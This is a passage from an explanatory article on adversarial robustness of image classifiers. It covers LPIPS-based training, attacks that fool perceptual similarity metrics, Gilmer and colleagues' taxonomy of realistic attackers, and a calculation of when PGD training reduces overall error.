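| JPEG frequencies | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Warping | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five attacks | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Strongest LPIPS attack | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

LPIPS training helped most against warping and recolouring, which can change many pixel values by a large amount while the picture looks much the same. It was slightly worse than l_2 training against l_2 changes. An image counts in the "all five" row only if the network withstands every attack on it, so the gain in that row comes from avoiding very weak results against any one attack.

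Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by measuring the images that the attacks produced. The l_p distances varied widely between attacks, so a ball covering them all would need a huge radius. The LPIPS distances were much more alike. On CIFAR-10, LPIPS training also beat training directly on the attacks used in the test, with 27.8% robust accuracy against all of them compared with 21.4%. However, its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

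Even after training against LPIPS changes, the network classified only 2.4% of images correctly under the strongest LPIPS attack (last row of the table).

### Fooling the distance

Adversarial images can fool the network that computes a learned distance, just as they fool the classifiers it helps to test. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, showed that LPIPS can assign a large distance to images that look alike and a small distance to images that look different.

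In one experiment, researchers altered photographs to bring them closer to an unrelated image, while keeping the LPIPS distance from each original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The results looked very different from the originals, and their l_2 distance was on average about 16 times that of the noisy copy. In another experiment, they made changes that were small under l_2 and hard to see but produced a very large LPIPS distance. With one version of LPIPS, the average distance between an altered image and its original was three times the typical distance between two different photographs.

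If the distance between very different pictures is small, the permitted set contains images that people might label differently. The set leaves out changes that people would not notice if the distance between nearly identical pictures is large. An attack may exploit the first failure by fooling the distance and the classifier together. Laidlaw and colleagues guarded against this by including images from their own LPIPS attacks in their test with human viewers.

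Kettunen and colleagues partly repaired the measure by applying the same random shift, flip, rescaling and colour change to both images, and averaging the distance over many such transformations. They also changed the network in several ways. In the first experiment, these changes reduced the l_2 distance an attacker could reach from about 16 times that of the noisy copy to 3 times. The repaired measure, E-LPIPS, agreed with human judgements about as often as ordinary LPIPS.

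Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, studied the problem on a larger scale. They started with sets of three pictures, a reference and two distorted versions of it, and kept the 12,227 sets for which all the human judges picked the same version as closer to the reference. They then altered that version slightly and checked whether a measure now ranked it as the farther one. The last two columns count only the sets for which the measure's ranking matched the judges' before the attack.

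| Measure | Agreed with people before attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| Structural similarity | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS, using AlexNet | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people most often before the attack, but was the easiest of these four to fool. DISTS, which is also learned, was almost as accurate and resisted PGD slightly better than l_2 did, so not every learned measure shares LPIPS's weakness. PGD changed each coordinate by at most about four brightness levels, on pictures 64 pixels square. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that people wouldn't notice these changes. They considered the one-pixel changes invisible too, but that is less certain in such a small picture.

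Ghildyal and Liu also tested E-LPIPS on images they had slightly warped to fool ordinary LPIPS. E-LPIPS reversed its ranking on 21% of the sets it had originally ranked correctly. The share rose to 33% when they added 20 steps of PGD to the warping.

Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that some of the best measures of similarity rely on deep networks, which makes it circular to use them to test whether deep networks are robust. The 2026 tests by Shirian, Scionis and their colleagues still used l_p norms to limit or measure the attacks.

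### Would an attacker stay inside the ball?

A perfect measure of what people notice would still be of little use for security if attackers don't need to go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they can submit:

- a given image, with changes that nobody can detect;
- a given image, altered in any way that keeps its content, such as a pirated boxing match that viewers can still enjoy;
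- anything that doesn't look suspicious, such as a disguised face that a guard would let pass;
- anything that delivers the attacker's content, such as spam or working malware;
- anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" gives plausible examples of every kind of attacker it considers except one who must make an undetectable change to a given image. Attackers may prefer a subtle change, since it gives them deniability or delays discovery. But if no subtle change works, they can make a larger one or start from a different image.

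Attackers in the usual examples also have easier options than changing pixel values. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can use a spray that overexposes the number plate in photographs, which would also defeat a human reviewer. Altering a few pixel values takes more skill and may not work on the real system.

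An attacker might not need to change an image at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that reduce accuracy on ordinary images make this easier. For example, Mądry and colleagues' PGD training made their network 2.6 times as likely to misclassify a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at l_infinity radius 0.3. The attacker could change the background in any way, but not the digit or its immediate surroundings. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts. Both kinds of change lie far outside the usual l_p balls.

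*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) extends the objection to systems that run without human supervision. If a program checks millions of faces, nobody looks at each picture, so an attacker has no reason to hide the change. Borji proposes testing classifiers on any change that preserves the correct answer, including visible ones. Robustness to all such changes is closer to what users want but much harder to test, because someone has to decide which changes preserve the answer.

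### A test worth passing anyway

The ball can still be useful even if no attacker would stay within it. If a tiny change leaves a picture's content the same, a good classifier should give the same answer, whatever caused the change. An l_p ball turns this requirement into a precise worst-case test in which the right answer is known for a vast number of images that nobody has labelled. According to Gilmer and colleagues, this was the original purpose. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems.

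Gilmer and colleagues accept much of this defence. They write that errors found by an optimiser are "still just errors" and worth removing if possible, and suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. Goodfellow, a co-author, adds in a note that basic research on small changes may later help with security too.

The defence of the l_p ball as a test works only at radii where people would keep the original label, and it doesn't imply that a classifier that passes is safe elsewhere. The background attack and the l_infinity-trained network's 0.5% score against five kinds of attack show how little robustness can carry over. Evaluation has also been harder than Goodfellow and colleagues hoped. The ball is precisely defined, but finding the worst image inside it is NP-hard in general, and Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later attacks showed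 to be weaker than reported.

Whether to give up ordinary accuracy for robustness to changes within the ball depends on how often attacks occur. In a dissenting passage of the same paper, Goodfellow argues that assuming no attacker is too optimistic in most cases, while assuming a constant attacker is too pessimistic. He says researchers should instead estimate the conditions in which the classifier will run.

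The earlier results for the CIFAR-10 networks of 2017 allow a simple calculation. Without an attack and under 20 steps of PGD, the ordinary network scored 95.2% and 3.5%, and the PGD-trained one 87.3% and 45.8%. If a fraction r of all images came from such an attacker, the overall accuracies would be

- 95.2 − 91.7r for the ordinary network;
- 87.3 − 41.5r for the PGD-trained network.

These are equal when r is about 0.16, so the PGD-trained network would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 16% of the images were attacked and the attackers kept to the l_infinity ball of radius 8/255.
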